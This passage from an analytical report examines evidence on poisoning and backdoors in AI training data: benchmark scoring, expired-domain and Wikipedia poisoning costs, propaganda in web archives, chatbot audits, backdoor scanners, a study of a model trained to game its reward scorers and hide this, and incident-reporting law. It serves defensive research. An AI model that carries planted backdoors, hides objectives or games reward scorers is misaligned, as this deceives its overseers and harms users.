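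The scoring rule also changed how teams behaved. TrojAI at first used cross-entropy, which penalises a detector by −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that is always 99.999% confident and wrong about 5 models in 100 would get an average penalty of about 0.58. One that is always 70% confident and wrong about 10 models in 100 would get 0.44, so it would rank higher despite making twice as many mistakes. Teams learned to limit the confidence their detectors reported, which took time they could have spent on detection.

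The programme eventually switched to a measure called ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. Later rounds in which teams had to remove backdoors needed another measure, which multiplied the share of the attack success rate removed by the share of normal accuracy kept. A repair that halves the attack success rate without any loss of accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that removes the backdoor completely but halves accuracy, although most users would not consider these equally good.

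In an April 2024 round on language models, four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on the 12 hidden test models. A poisoned model was included in the round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers later ran the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, some scores fell, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, similar weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. The admission rule for test models may therefore have decided the result of the April 2024 round, although it made little difference in the earlier one.

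The small number of models makes these scores hard to interpret. If 6 of the 12 test models had a backdoor, there are 924 ways to choose which six to rank highest, and only one gives a perfect score. A team that submitted a random ranking every 12 hours for a year would have a 55% chance of getting a perfect score at least once. Real teams' programs did much better than guessing and took longer to run, but the analysis used each team's best submission, which favours lucky results. The table of datasets lists no holdout set for this round, so the testers couldn't use one to check the results as they usually did.

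Test sets were small mostly because of cost. The first round in 2020 had 1,200 models, but the April 2024 round had only 24 because large language models are so expensive to train. The testers also trained about 28,000 models that they didn't use in the official rounds because the models either failed to meet the accuracy requirements or were surplus. The small test sets made later rounds least reliable for the models that people now worry about most. Reese and colleagues list larger models, agents and more sophisticated attacks among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all.

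TrojAI also tested defences that work without the training data. Teams received finished models, as a customer realistically would from a supplier. The scores therefore provide almost no information about whether a developer can find poisoned documents in its own corpus, a problem the programme largely left out. A similar programme for training data would have to hide poison in large corpora and let teams search them. It could probably plant far more test cases for the same money, because testing a filter doesn't require training a model each time.

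Hidden tests limit outside checking, because outsiders usually can't see whether the organiser has mislabelled a model or written a faulty question. Wu and colleagues mention an example from outside security, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, whose questions are hidden. Its creator, Epoch AI, did not disclose OpenAI's funding of the benchmark until after OpenAI had announced its own results on it. Epoch AI also later found errors in some of the questions. Neither problem proves that the results were wrong, but outsiders had to rely on Epoch AI to learn of both.

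An organiser can reduce this problem by publishing each hidden test after its round ends. Outsiders can then check the labels and repeat the scoring, although the organiser has to pay for a new hidden test. Before publication, an independent auditor could inspect a random sample of the test cases. Keeping tests hidden also prevents developers from training on the poisoned questions.

### New versions and expiry dates

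Benchmark designers can also publish numbered versions, adding new attacks and removing errors while keeping the old versions available. The main drawback is that scores from different versions aren't comparable unless somebody reruns the older methods. Xu and colleagues needed up to 1 hour 40 minutes for an attack on a small image network trained from scratch. At that rate, 100 trials of one attack take about a week on a single graphics card, and ten attacks take more than two months. Language models would require far more computation, so most researchers would probably reuse the old scores despite the change of version.

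When a benchmark has no new version, researchers keep using the old one. Xu and colleagues built their 2026 study on the 2021 benchmark, which was reasonable because it let them examine well-known attacks under familiar conditions. But they left out the convex polytope attack because it takes over an hour per attack, compared with 40 and 100 seconds for two of the others. Researchers can therefore use the same benchmark and still test different sets of attacks. A version number should refer to a complete list of tests, and researchers who skip some of them should say so next to their results.

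An expiry date on test results would stop companies from advertising a defence based on a test it passed years ago. It would also force developers to pay for retesting even when nothing relevant has changed, which would be hardest on small companies and university groups. Any fixed period is somewhat arbitrary, since an important new attack could appear a week after the test or not for three years.

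It would be better for a result to expire after a specific event, such as the publication of an attack that defeats the defence or a major change to the developer's training pipeline. Somebody would have to watch for such events, and outsiders usually can't see changes to a private pipeline. A fixed limit of perhaps a year or two could be a fallback when nobody is watching. Expired tests should stay available, because researchers need them to tell whether a new defence is better or has only faced easier attacks.

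## What outsiders can learn from training data and deployed models

Outsiders can also look for real poisoned data instead of making their own. Anyone can search a public training corpus or question a deployed chatbot, and specialists can inspect any open-weight model. Outsiders have found many openings for attackers and plenty of propaganda in web archives, but in the searches described here, nobody traced a commercial chatbot's behaviour to text planted in its training data.

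### What $60 could buy in a public dataset

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer published the list. If a website's domain name has expired by then, a stranger can buy it and put different images at the same addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could have controlled by buying expired domains that had hosted the images. Controlling at least 0.01% of each dataset would have cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset according to the paper's text, or 0.01% to 0.61% according to its table, which also covers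 three newer datasets.

To test whether this would be enough, the team replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen image the label they wanted. In a second test, they got a safety filter to treat a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time. The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so the researchers had to use images that already had suitable captions, and they chose ones whose domains cost $1,000 in total. The $60 figure is therefore the price of some images and may not cover a working attack.

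Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains from each and logging the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent only error messages.

They also studied Wikipedia, where a snapshot can preserve a false edit even if volunteers soon remove it. They used records of past edits to estimate that an attacker who timed edits well could have got false text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They did not test this by editing pages, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's edit limits and account blocks would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

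Six of the ten datasets are now safer because they include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program. However, the check rejects many images that websites have only resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file. Requiring a match would therefore exclude 62% of the available images, mostly because of resizing or re-encoding. The three newer datasets, released after the researchers first published their findings, still have no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each snapshot for a day so that editors can correct it, which they estimate would catch 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%.

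These findings measure exposure, but Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. For the 2018 dataset, they had the original images and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain matched, and it belonged to a trader who showed advertisements. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the originals. About 183 million images on 4.2 million domains seemed to have changed, so they inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

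The first search is good evidence that nobody had poisoned that dataset on a large scale by buying domains. The second is much weaker evidence, because the researchers inspected only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed images. Neither search covers other ways of poisoning a dataset, such as hacking a website whose owner hasn't changed.

### Why random samples miss poison

Searching a text corpus is harder still. In the 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, or 420,000 of 260 billion tokens. If the other documents were about the same length, the corpus had about 155 million documents, and about one in 620,000 was poisoned.

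If one in 620,000 documents is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − 1/620,000)^*n*. For a sample of 10,000, this is about 1.6%. A 95% chance requires about 1.9 million documents, which one person working full-time would need about 15 years to read at a minute each.

The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned documents. Gibberish after an odd phrase looks much like the broken text common on the web, so one such document would be weak evidence of poisoning. Two documents with the same phrase would be more suspicious, but the reader would need to sample about 2.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least two. A plausible false claim about a medicine might not stand out even if it appeared in two sampled documents.

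Software can scan the whole corpus instead of a sample, but it produces false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 clean documents, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones. If 1% of a corpus were propaganda, a random sample of 300 documents would have a 95% chance of including some.

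With a provenance record, investigators can search for suspicious sources instead of suspicious text. Suppose the 250 documents came from 40 small websites that all changed owners in the same month. Each document might look ordinary, but a query on domain, owner and date could find the whole group in minutes. If the developer also logged a hash of each document at collection, investigators could check whether the text changed before training. Once they find one poisoned document, they can use the log to find everything else from the same source and every model trained on it.

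These records usually include a forum page's address but not the identity of each commenter, so an attacker who spreads 250 comments across 250 unrelated websites might leave no pattern in them.

### What developers disclose about closed corpora

Commercial developers usually describe their training data only in general terms. For example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, lists public web pages, data from other companies and contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and artificial data. It doesn't name the websites or give the amount of data from each kind of source.

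The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers have to name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers can describe most other data in general terms. They have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

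These summaries could help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its articles, which fits the law's aim of helping copyright holders, but they are nearly useless for finding poisoned data. An attacker's new website with 250 pages would be far too small to appear on the list. If the attacker posted on a large forum instead, the forum would be listed whether or not the attack had happened. A list of domains also leaves out the text, the collection dates and what the developer filtered out, so outsiders have nothing to search.

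### Pravda pages in web archives

The Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked fake news sites, is probably the best-studied suspected attempt to influence language models. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few readers. One of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard and several research groups suspect that the network writes for search engines and AI models instead of people.

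Some of these articles have reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports finding 37 of the network's English pages in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl collects around 2 billion pages a month, so even if all 40,000 had been in one monthly release, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

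That is many more than 250 documents, but those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, while Pravda articles cover many subjects. A better comparison is the experiment by Graf and colleagues on planted preferences for a company, in which 0.001% poison shifted small models by about two percentage points before post-training. All of that poison concerned one pair of companies, so Pravda's pages would probably have a smaller effect on any single topic, except on topics that few other websites cover.

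DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had reached a finished model. Its researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about biological laboratories in Ukraine. It couldn't reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The researchers couldn't run a useful test on the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

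DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" goes too far as a claim about data poisoning. The test is good evidence that Meta's model trained on the RT article, but RT publishes openly for human readers and may not have had AI in mind. DFRLab also takes the failure to complete text from Reliable Russian News as evidence that archived pages don't always end up in training data. That may be true, but models often can't recite text that appeared only once or twice in their training data, so failing to complete a page doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it.

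Brandizzi, who has worked on training a multilingual language model, got a much larger count in *The Digital Poisoners*. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the network and found nearly 2 million matches for 2024 alone. This count excluded English, while DFRLab counted only English pages, but that can't explain the whole difference. The matches begin in 2013 and had reached 880,000 a year by 2020, two years before the network launched. Ukrainian and Slovak pages made up 68% of the matches, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have mainstream newspapers called *Pravda* or something similar, so the search probably caught a lot of ordinary journalism. When Brandizzi compared the text with typical propaganda phrases, only 2.68% of the documents qualified as hardcore propaganda.

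Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, and found 30 matches per million documents in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He suggests that the filters often miss subtle propaganda. But if most of the matches are real newspaper articles, their high ratings were correct. Because the dataset is public, outsiders could check this by reading a few hundred of the roughly 22,000 high-quality matches.

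### Two audits of the same propaganda

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial chatbots, so they ask the chatbots questions. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, ran a similar test that April and found a rate of 5%.

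| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in 3 styles | 13 prompts: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure Pravda claims |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions and the scoring. In a third of NewsGuard's prompts, the analysts posed as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes adding instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. In another third, they treated the false claim as true and asked for details. The 34% figure combines these with neutral questions, so it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning, whereas Alyukov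 and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

The 5% is not very precise either. Each of the 13 prompts produced 32 of the 416 responses, or nearly 8%, so replacing just one prompt could raise the result to almost 13%. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, so an audit without Gemini would have found a much lower rate. The companies also had about six weeks between the two audits to respond to NewsGuard's report.

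The audits found similar rates of links to Pravda sites. In the second audit, the five prompts from NewsGuard produced 14 links in 160 responses, or 9%, compared with 12% in NewsGuard's own test.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' Pravda links to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links came from NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones, and none from the 96 responses about widely debunked claims. They argue that if propagandists had influenced the models, the links would appear across all types of prompt. This isn't convincing, because planted training text would also have the most effect on topics where there is little other text. The two explanations are also compatible, since a network that republishes everything in dozens of languages will fill many data voids without targeting them.

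### Why questions can't show where an answer came from

A chatbot with live search can repeat a Pravda claim either because the claim was in its training data or because it has just retrieved the page. Researchers can sometimes tell which from the timing. In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. The developer would have had at most two weeks to collect the article, train on it and release the model, so the chatbot almost certainly found it by searching.

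The same applies to an example in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and within 24 hours leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, that is far too fast for the ranking to have reached them through training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which groups spreading false information to mislead AI got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Trump had died of rabies.

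Timing doesn't help trace the source of older claims, such as the story about biological laboratories, which had been online for years. Links aren't conclusive either, because a chatbot may add one to an answer it would have given anyway. In the April audit, 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. Those 17 could have come from training or other websites, or the chatbot could have made them up.

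Some developers let users turn live search off, which rules it out as the explanation for a false answer but leaves the others. One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" He never did, but a model that tends to accept whatever a question assumes could invent a reason without having seen any Pravda pages. Auditors could measure this tendency by asking about false claims they made up themselves. If a model without search accepted 20% of the invented claims and 33% of Pravda's, only the 13-point difference would suggest that it had learned anything from propaganda.

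Even then, the auditors couldn't attribute the difference to Pravda. According to NewsGuard, the network copies all its stories from Russian state media and other sources, so a model could have learned the same claim from the original source. To find out which version the claim came from, investigators need the developer's log of the pages the chatbot read for each answer and a search of the developer's training corpus for both versions of the story.

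Results also go out of date. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims that NewsGuard had tested (UTS, 2025). The companies may have retrained their models, blocked the network's domains or changed their search engines. Outsiders can't tell which, and they can't test the chatbots as they were in March.

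### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain have announced that they want to damage AI models, whereas researchers have to infer the intention in the Pravda case. The project began in January 2026 and tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect poisoned training data. Futurism reports that its members work for major US AI companies, but this rests on one source who spoke to another news site, The Register.

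Outsiders can't tell whether Poison Fountain has had any effect. They could look for its material on public websites or in Common Crawl. The organisers may know how often crawlers visit, because web servers normally log requests. Only the AI companies know how many pages their crawlers kept, how many their filters removed and how many reached training. A new model could be worse at some task for many reasons besides poisoning. If it weren't worse, the poison could have failed at any stage, and a company whose filters had caught all of it would have little reason to announce this.

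Finding strange text in a public corpus wouldn't prove that the campaign was working, or even that the campaign had produced the text. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that website owners use to feed nonsense to crawlers. The program is meant to make scraping unprofitable, because crawlers overload websites. Similar nonsense can therefore come from someone trying to damage a model or from someone trying to keep crawlers off their website.

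### What access to weights and data adds

The best-known comparison of different levels of access is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score its answers during training, and to hide this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

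This result fits the expectation that deeper access helps, but there were only four teams, and the fourth may have been less skilled or less lucky. The exercise also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the three successful teams had both. The training data included invented documents about the scoring flaws, so a team that searched it could find direct clues, whereas a real poisoner would try to leave less obvious ones. However, the hidden objective affected the model's ordinary answers, which gave the fourth team a better chance than it would have had against a backdoor that has no effect without its trigger.

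Backdoor scanners try to detect poisoning from the model alone. Microsoft's 2026 scanner relies on models memorising the poisoned data they were trained on. It has the model generate text freely and searches the output for pieces of a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models that wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest commercial models.

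Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 13 tests, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 21%. Even a low rate matters because most models are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real backdoor it found, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

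The scanner also depends on the poison showing up in free writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 free-writing samples was related to the backdoor. The researchers used another model to sort the samples and told it what to look for, but a real investigator would have to notice the one relevant sample without knowing the subject.

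Other scanners have different limitations. BAIT queries a model without inspecting its internals and looks for outputs that are suspiciously easy to produce. In tests for *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it failed to detect a backdoor whose trigger was not a word or phrase, either finding nothing or reporting unrelated text. Another method, STRIP, detected the same backdoor only when the test inputs happened to activate it.

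*TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scanner for the small image-generator add-ons that many people download from strangers. It tries every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time. The top results included the trigger itself, parts of longer triggers, and words with similar meanings or spellings, most of which also set off the backdoor. Investigators therefore don't have to guess the exact trigger. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, so the method would have difficulty finding a phrase whose individual words have no effect on their own.

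Researchers who already know the trigger can learn much more from the weights. The developers of Gaperon, a family of open language models, planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training that makes the models switch languages after a Latin phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces which attention heads, small components that pass information between words, process the trigger. The researchers compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for the model's normal choice of language. The overlap scores imply that the two groups shared three to six heads. Models of this size have hundreds of heads, so that much overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers suggest that defenders could look for backdoors in the parts of a model that normally handle the affected behaviour.

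*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same family's 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger's signal took a form that the model's ordinary language processing doesn't use. A defence that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it. Both findings can be true because one head can carry several kinds of signal. But both teams knew the Latin phrase from the start, so neither showed that weights alone are enough to find an unknown backdoor.

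It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to predict whether it was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these classifiers were trained without any examples of the trigger. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and the method requires access to the model's internal activity while it is in use. For a commercial chatbot, normally only the developer has that access.

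None of these scanners identifies the documents that caused a backdoor, but an outsider with access to the training corpus could often find them by searching for the recovered trigger. A computer can search 155 million documents for an exact phrase quite quickly. An outsider with only the weights could not trace the trigger to its source or tell whether an attacker had planted it.

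## Reporting incidents to regulators and sharing them between companies

A developer that finds poisoned documents can check things that outsiders can't, such as which documents entered training and how the model behaved afterwards. It could report its findings to a regulator or warn other developers that may have collected the same pages. Bieringer and colleagues expect more incident records to come directly from companies as reporting becomes mandatory. Mandatory reporting may add few records of poisoning, though, because nearly all the legal duties in force by late 2026 apply only after serious harm. They don't cover poison that a developer removes before training or backdoors that nobody has triggered yet.

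### What a report would contain

Bieringer and colleagues have written a taxonomy for AI security incidents, which in practice is a long reporting form. They based it on calls with twelve specialists in areas such as AI security and market oversight. One part of the form describes a vulnerability, and the other describes an incident in which somebody exploited it. Both parts have fields for an identification number, a date and a reporter, who can stay anonymous.

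Suppose a firm sells a chatbot to pharmacies. Some months after release, it discovers that its training data included 300 forum posts falsely claiming that two medicines are safe to take together. Two patients have become ill because pharmacists relied on the chatbot's answers. The firm might fill in the form like this:

| Part of the form | Question | The firm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Where did the training data come from? | A public health forum, copied in March |
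| Vulnerability | Do the weights come from an existing model? | Yes, an open model that the firm fine-tuned |
| Vulnerability | What was the attack? | Data poisoning |
| Incident | Who had access to the data? | Anyone could post on the forum; only staff could edit the firm's copy |
| Incident | Which security measures were in place? | A filter for duplicates, which missed reworded posts |
| Incident | Did somebody cause this on purpose? | Probably; 12 linked accounts wrote all 300 posts in a week |
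| Incident | What harm resulted? | Two patients became ill |
| Incident | Could other AI systems be affected? | Yes, any that trained on the same forum |

This report would answer most of the questions that the public records on Tay and VirusTotal leave open. Other developers could also use it to check whether they had copied the same forum.

Each vulnerability can be linked to several incidents, and each incident to several vulnerabilities. If nine other firms trained on the forum and their chatbots also harmed people, the database would hold ten incidents linked to one vulnerability. A researcher measuring how often attackers try poisoning would count one campaign, whereas a health regulator would care about all ten incidents. Most existing databases don't let users easily distinguish campaigns from incidents.

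### The same 300 posts, found before training

Now suppose an engineer notices the 300 posts a week before training and deletes them. The attacker did the same thing, but the posts never affected an AI system and nobody became ill. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an incident only if harm follows, so this is a near miss.

The firm might also find the posts after release but before any pharmacist has asked about the two medicines. The model's integrity would already be compromised, but there would be no harm and so no incident. A working backdoor in a widely used model would likewise fall outside the definition until somebody triggered it and caused damage.

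The firm could still file the vulnerability part of the form, which doesn't require an incident. But the questions about access, existing security measures and the attacker's intent are all in the incident part. In reporting the deleted posts, the firm would therefore disclose that it trains on a public forum, but might leave out that 12 linked accounts had tried to exploit this and how the engineer caught them. These details would help researchers most in estimating how often attackers try. Bieringer and colleagues say that users can drop questions that don't suit them. Letting users add incident questions to a vulnerability report would be an easy fix.

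A rule that requires companies to report only incidents that caused harm also distorts comparisons between them. A developer that checks its data carefully finds poison early and has nothing to report, while a careless one finds it after customers complain. Such a rule may be fair for identifying bad products, but it excludes evidence about attackers from the companies best at detecting them.

Reporting every near miss would be impractical, because developers' filters delete huge amounts of junk and nobody knows why most of it was written. A workable rule might require reports only for groups of items that show signs of coordination, such as the same false claim posted by linked accounts. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but regulators could adjust it after seeing how many reports they received.

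### How consistently people fill in the form

Three of the researchers used the taxonomy to label five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels that coders share divided by the number of different labels they used. The average was 0.71, which is what two coders would score if they each used six labels and shared five, and the range was 0.65 to 0.78. ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was about 0.55, so Bieringer and colleagues recommend using language models only to support them.

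Five incidents are a small sample, and all three coders had helped develop the taxonomy. A company's lawyer filling in the form for the first time would probably agree with them less. The coders disagreed most about the type of harm, which is a problem because whether an event counts as an incident depends on harm. Bieringer and colleagues attribute this disagreement to two coders' inexperience with classifying harm, and conclude that coders need guidelines. The coders also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems. There is no standard way to assess this, although other companies would need the answer to decide whether to search their own data.

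### From the taxonomy to an ETSI standard

Bieringer and colleagues report that ETSI, a European standards organisation, selected their proposed framework in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. They write in the abstract that the framework has already served as the basis for an established standard, but later discuss what could follow "if" ETSI accepts it. ETSI therefore seems not to have adopted it yet.

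ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (March 2026) describes a shared directory of incident collections. An organisation that holds incident data publishes a short record with the collection's name, address, contact and terms of access. Any connected server can copy these records, so no central body has to run the system. A company could list its poisoning reports in the directory without making them public, and researchers would at least know whom to ask for access.

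ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) specifies a common format for incident reports. According to Part 1, this format comes from the OECD's general model of AI incidents. Part 1 also explains that people working on AI safety need different information from those working on AI security, and it lists a separate Part 3 for security. The taxonomy presumably belongs in Part 3, since the OECD's model was not designed around attackers.

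ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have a parallel proposal. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence* describes it as a framework for reports on AI incidents "that have occurred", which suggests that it would also exclude near misses. Several formats are manageable if software can convert between them, but conversion can't add information that was never collected. Each format therefore needs fields for where the training data came from and whether the event was an attack.

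### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that companies use to select job applicants. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Regulators will probably receive few reports under Article 73 before those dates.

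Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that the EU considers capable of causing large-scale risks to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, describes in more detail what to report. According to Bieringer and colleagues, this includes affected models, root causes and fail-safe measures. A signatory that traced a serious incident to poisoned data would therefore have to report the poisoning as the cause.

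Both articles depend on the act's definition of a serious incident. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a compromised system triggers the duty to report only if it causes harm. If somebody poisoned a hiring tool so that it rejected women, the provider would probably have to report it, because discrimination breaches fundamental rights. If the provider discovered the backdoor before any employer used the tool, it would not have to report it. The code also mentions serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. Poisoned data that an attacker planted by breaking into a developer's storage might count as one, but poisoned data left on a public website probably wouldn't.

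In the US, the main reporting duties come from states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release, and protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. California then passed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These incidents include unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

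Poisoning fits this list poorly. An attacker who plants text on a website eventually changes the weights, but only through the developer's own training, so lawyers could dispute whether the change is unauthorised. The list also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and this category doesn't require death or injury. A backdoor that taught a model to evade monitoring might therefore be reportable before it injured anyone.

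New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

| Law | Would poisoning be reportable? | Who receives the report? | Can researchers read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | If a poisoned high-risk system causes serious harm | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No right of access |
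| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | If it causes serious harm, and perhaps if the attacker broke into the developer's systems | The AI Office | No right of access |
| California's SB 53 | In most cases only after death, injury or catastrophe | The Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably in similar cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably only annual summaries |

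The two states' laws and Article 55 wouldn't apply to the pharmacy firm, because it fine-tuned a small model that someone else had trained. Yet models from companies like this, which have narrow datasets and few security staff, may be easier to poison than those from the largest developers.

The laws could still produce useful evidence in serious cases, especially if regulators ask about root causes. But a company can report a root cause only if it has kept the relevant data. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the code of practice recognises this problem, since not everything can be reconstructed afterwards. For poisoning, the company would need provenance records from before training, and a duty to report incidents doesn't by itself make companies keep those records.

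### A proposal to report weakened safety claims

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different trigger for reporting. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer would write a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in this argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The proposal is based on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, which treat near misses or early warning signs as incidents.

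This approach would catch some backdoors before they caused harm. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and a tester then finds a phrase that switches the refusals off. The finding weakens the claim, so the developer would have to report the phrase even if no criminal had used it.

Poison found before training is harder to classify, and Ortega's proposal concerns models that are already public. If a filter removes 300 poisoned documents from the data for the next model, that arguably supports a claim that the filters work. If an engineer finds them by luck after the filters let them through, the claim looks weaker, even for the current model, which probably relied on similar filters. The agency would learn about the second case only if the developer had made a claim about filtering. A developer could therefore reduce its reporting by making fewer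 or vaguer claims, unless the agency rejected such arguments.

The proposal also covers only extreme threats. It would probably not cover a campaign to make chatbots recommend one carmaker, or even the false claims about medicines.

### Voluntary exchange between companies

Companies can also share information voluntarily. MITRE runs an AI incident sharing initiative where organisations can submit incidents and exchange anonymised data. Bieringer and colleagues consider it similar to their own proposal, but say theirs covers a system's intended purpose, supply chain and existing security measures in more detail. The supply chain matters most for poisoning because it includes the origin of the training data.

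The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that the forum helps some leading companies coordinate, but that gaps remain in who takes part, how deeply it covers security and how regularly members share operational details. They suggest an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI, through which companies in the sector would exchange security information. Finance, energy and healthcare already have ISACs. The White House also called for an AI ISAC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

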